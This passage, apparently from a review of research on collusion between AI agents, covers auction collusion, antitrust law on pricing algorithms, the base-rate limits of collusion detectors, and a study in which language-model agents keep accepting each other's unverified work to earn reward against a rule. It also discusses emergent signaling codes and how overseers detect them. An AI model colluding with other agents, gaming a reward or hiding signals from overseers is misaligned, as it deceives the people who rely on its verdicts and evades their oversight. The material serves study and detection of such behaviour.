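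Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, raise the more basic objection that bidders can cost an auctioneer money even when no single bidder's bids are unusual. Suppose two bidders each bid between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and the auctioneer receives the higher bid. The auctioneer gets $66.67 on average if they bid independently, but only $50 if their bids always match. Each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases, so a test that examines one bidder at a time will flag the matching bidders no more often than honest ones. Xu and colleagues argue that a regret audit can miss them too if honest bids also vary in ways the auditor can't explain.

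Comparing the two bidders would expose a perfect match, but collusion is harder to identify in real markets. In 24 days of bids from Ethereum blockchain auctions, Xu and colleagues found strong correlations even between pairs of bidders they treated as honest. To keep false alarms at 5%, a screen would have to ignore correlations below a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81, depending on how they cleaned the data.

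They also tested bidding agents built on 20 language models. After they removed the effect of everything an auditor could see, pairs of agents built on the same model had an average correlation of 0.053, while pairs built on different models had almost none. This confirms that a shared model can link bidders that never communicate. But 0.053 is about a tenth of the lowest threshold, so the loss to an auctioneer would probably be much smaller than in the extreme example.

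The same data could come from a conspiracy or from one firm lawfully bidding under several names, so Xu and colleagues recommend counting the independent decision-makers in a market. In the Ethereum data, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators. Grouping the identities by operator more than tripled a standard measure of market concentration.

### Agreement and parallel conduct in law

Whether firms' pricing breaks competition law depends mostly on how they arrived at their prices. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that a price-fixing case under Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires proof of an agreement between competitors. Two petrol stations that watch each other and both keep their prices high, without agreeing to, have not broken this law.

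Hartline, Long and Zhang trace how US courts reached this position. Rulings in 1939 and 1946 found illegal collusion without an explicit agreement, but by 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Without direct proof of an agreement, a plaintiff needs parallel conduct plus evidence that tends to rule out independent decisions. In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, agreed that such pricing is undesirable but raised a practical problem, asking how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions.

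*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that courts tolerate tacit collusion because people find it difficult and unstable, and that this reason no longer holds for AI agents. The argument fits the language models that kept prices high in some simulated markets. It fits much less well with Lee's market of one seller from each of four companies, because profits there stayed close to the competitive level. Software also makes Breyer's problem somewhat easier, since a regulator could have a program retrained without access to rivals' prices, though the program might then also fail to undercut those prices.

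An emergent signaling channel is hard to fit into this framework. Proof that one seller's messages reveal its plans and that a rival acts on them comes closer to evidence of communication than matching prices do. But the firms may not know that the channel exists, and *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* notes that it may be impossible to attribute intent to an AI agent in the traditional sense.

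EU law also prohibits concerted practices, in which firms have not reached a full agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of competing. Parallel prices alone are weak evidence of this. In the 1993 *Wood Pulp* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. It also held that the producers' advance price announcements to customers were not illegal in themselves.

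Public announcements carry more legal risk when customers can't rely on them. The European Commission investigated container shipping lines that regularly announced price increases weeks in advance, because it was concerned that the lines were testing each other's intentions. In 2016, the lines promised to publish more complete prices, treat them as binding maximums and announce them no more than 31 days ahead. A learned code in the last digits of a price would not benefit customers, which counts against the code under the Commission's 2023 guidelines. The Commission would still have to attribute the code to the firms.

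### New US rules on pricing software

US measures of 2025 and 2026 mainly concern software that competitors share. The best-known case involves RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department alleged that landlords used it to share confidential data and align their rents. In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement that restricts algorithms using sensitive data that is less than a year old or relates to active leases (LexBlog, *2025 antitrust round up*, 2026). RealPage did not admit liability. In a separate case brought by renters, a federal court has approved settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026).

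Three states passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025:

- **California:** The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to every industry. Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that it covers "common" algorithms, which have at least two users and rely on competitors' data. It prohibits using them as part of a conspiracy or coercing others to adopt their recommendations.
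- **New York:** The law took effect in December 2025 and covers only residential rents. As JD Supra's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting* points out, it prohibits the use of such tools, which California's law does not. In September 2026, a federal judge blocked enforcement of part of it, finding RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed on free-speech grounds, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. New York asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage was opposing that request in late October.
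- **Connecticut:** The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and also covers only residential rents. Unlike the other two, it exempts publicly available data about competitors, as Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* notes.

In Congress, Democrats reintroduced the End Rent Fixing Act in November 2025.

None of the three state laws clearly covers two sellers that run separate learning programs and react to each other's public prices, though California's comes closest. According to the California Legislature's analysis, that law also makes any conspiracy case under the state's antitrust act easier to start, because the complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to exclude independent action. The plaintiff must still prove a conspiracy. Two firms that license the same language model and give it each other's prices might count as users of a common algorithm, but that alone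 would not make them conspirators.

### When collusion is rare

Even a good detector mostly produces false alarms if few agents collude. Suppose a platform hosts 10,000 pairs of agents, of which 10 are colluding. If b is the share of pairs that collude, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is

rb / [rb + f(1 − b)]

The table applies this to the probes Mohsin and Rahman tested on committees, assuming the probes work equally well on pairs. It also includes a stricter alarm that detects 70% of collusion with a 0.1% false alarm rate.

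| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger probe | 86% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Decision probe | 45% | 1% | 4 or 5 | 100 | 4% |
| Stricter alarm | 70% | 0.1% | 7 | 10 | 41% |
| Stronger probe in an unfamiliar setting | 100% | 28% | 10 | 2,797 | 0.4% |

The stricter alarm misses about two more colluding pairs than the stronger probe but wrongly flags 90 fewer honest ones. Showing that an alarm is this strict takes a lot of testing. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 honest runs would still have a 5% chance of containing no false alarms. Mohsin and Rahman also found that a threshold no longer guaranteed its false-alarm rate once they changed the wording of the prompts.

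A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the overseer follows up the stronger probe's alerts with a message-swapping test that catches 80% of colluding pairs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. About 7 colluding and 5 honest pairs would remain, so most of the remaining alerts would be correct. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, but honest pairs with a legitimate private channel might well trigger both.

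The calculation also depends on how common collusion is, which the overseer rarely knows. If 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs were colluding, the stronger probe would produce 860 true alerts and 90 false ones. Collusion can be that common where the incentives are strong. By Shi and colleagues' definition, it appeared in 94% of runs across ten models in the mutual-review task they designed.

### What each overseer can establish

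A company that runs both agents on models it can inspect has the most options. It can read the agents' instructions and rewards, which may reveal shared incentives directly. It can use probes as a first screen, then swap messages to test whether information is passing between the agents. It also knows what each agent was allowed to tell the other, which it needs to distinguish collusion from legitimate teamwork.

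A platform that keeps full logs and can replay the agents can test for a private channel by rewording messages, even without access to the agents' activations. If it can't replay them, it can look for dependence in the logs and reword a random half of the messages in transit. The platform's main limitation is that it doesn't know the agents' private information. An auction site, for example, may find that one seller reacts to another's wording but be unable to tell what the wording reveals.

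A regulator with only price data can look for unusual dependence between sellers, but it cannot distinguish a signaling channel from a common cause it has no data on. Measuring calibrated regret requires sales data and a plausible range of costs as well as prices. With these limits, a regulator is better able to choose whom to investigate than to prove what happened.

Access to the pricing programs would help considerably, even without source code or training data. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, consider an auditor who can query a fixed program for the price it would charge in any situation. The auditor draws a map in which each point is a pair of current prices and an arrow leads from it to the pair the programs would choose next. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the map would have 225 points. Reward-and-punishment schemes tend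 to give these maps a distinctive shape, with many routes running through the same point and many arrows leading straight to the prices where the market settles. Both features correlated strongly with excess profits among Q-learning sellers. The method would be much harder to apply to a language model whose prices depend on a long price history and its own notes, because the map would be enormous.

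An auditor with this access could also force an agent to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did. This would provide direct evidence of any threat to punish price cuts, which a price record may never contain if no agent undercuts the others.

### Ending collusion once it has formed

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used Shi and colleagues' mutual-review task to test what stops agents that are already colluding. The rules allow an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but messages are limited to 200 characters and the shortest logs are about 2,000. The agents earn points for correct verdicts, so accepting usually raises their score. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted despite the rule.

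For each of three models, he saved 15 histories at the point where a pair had accepted each other's work twice. He then continued each history under different conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes that were collusive.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
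| Penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continued | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continued | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, but stopping the reward was not enough to end collusion once it had begun. Stopping the reward and replacing one agent ended joint acceptance, but only because the new agent refused to accept unverified work. The remaining agent kept accepting it in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When one agent was replaced but the reward continued, collusion usually returned, even when the new agent was a different model.

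Wiping both memories ended collusion completely only when the reward had also stopped. With the reward still in place, the DeepSeek pairs were soon colluding in 79% of episodes. Partial wipes were unreliable, since deleting past messages ended collusion between GPT-6-Luna agents but made no difference to collusion between DeepSeek agents.

The most effective remedy was to fix the cause by lifting the message limit, so that agents could send complete logs. The reward stayed in place, but agents no longer had to break the rule to earn it. Cahyono then planted faults in one agent's work. Across the three models, its previously colluding partners accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces of work, while agents whose memories he had wiped accepted none.

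These results come from one task with an impossible rule, and Cahyono himself regards the agents' first acceptances as a reasonable adaptation to it. The belief that summaries are good enough persisted, and an agent can apply that belief with any partner. A private code depends much more on the particular pair. Dineen and colleagues' receivers usually could not read a sender's updates without the history they shared, so replacing one agent would probably disrupt such a code more than it disrupted collusion here.

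It is also unclear whether the results apply to markets. Cahyono tried two simulated markets, but even new agents did not compete reliably in them, so he could not distinguish lasting collusion from the agents' normal pricing.
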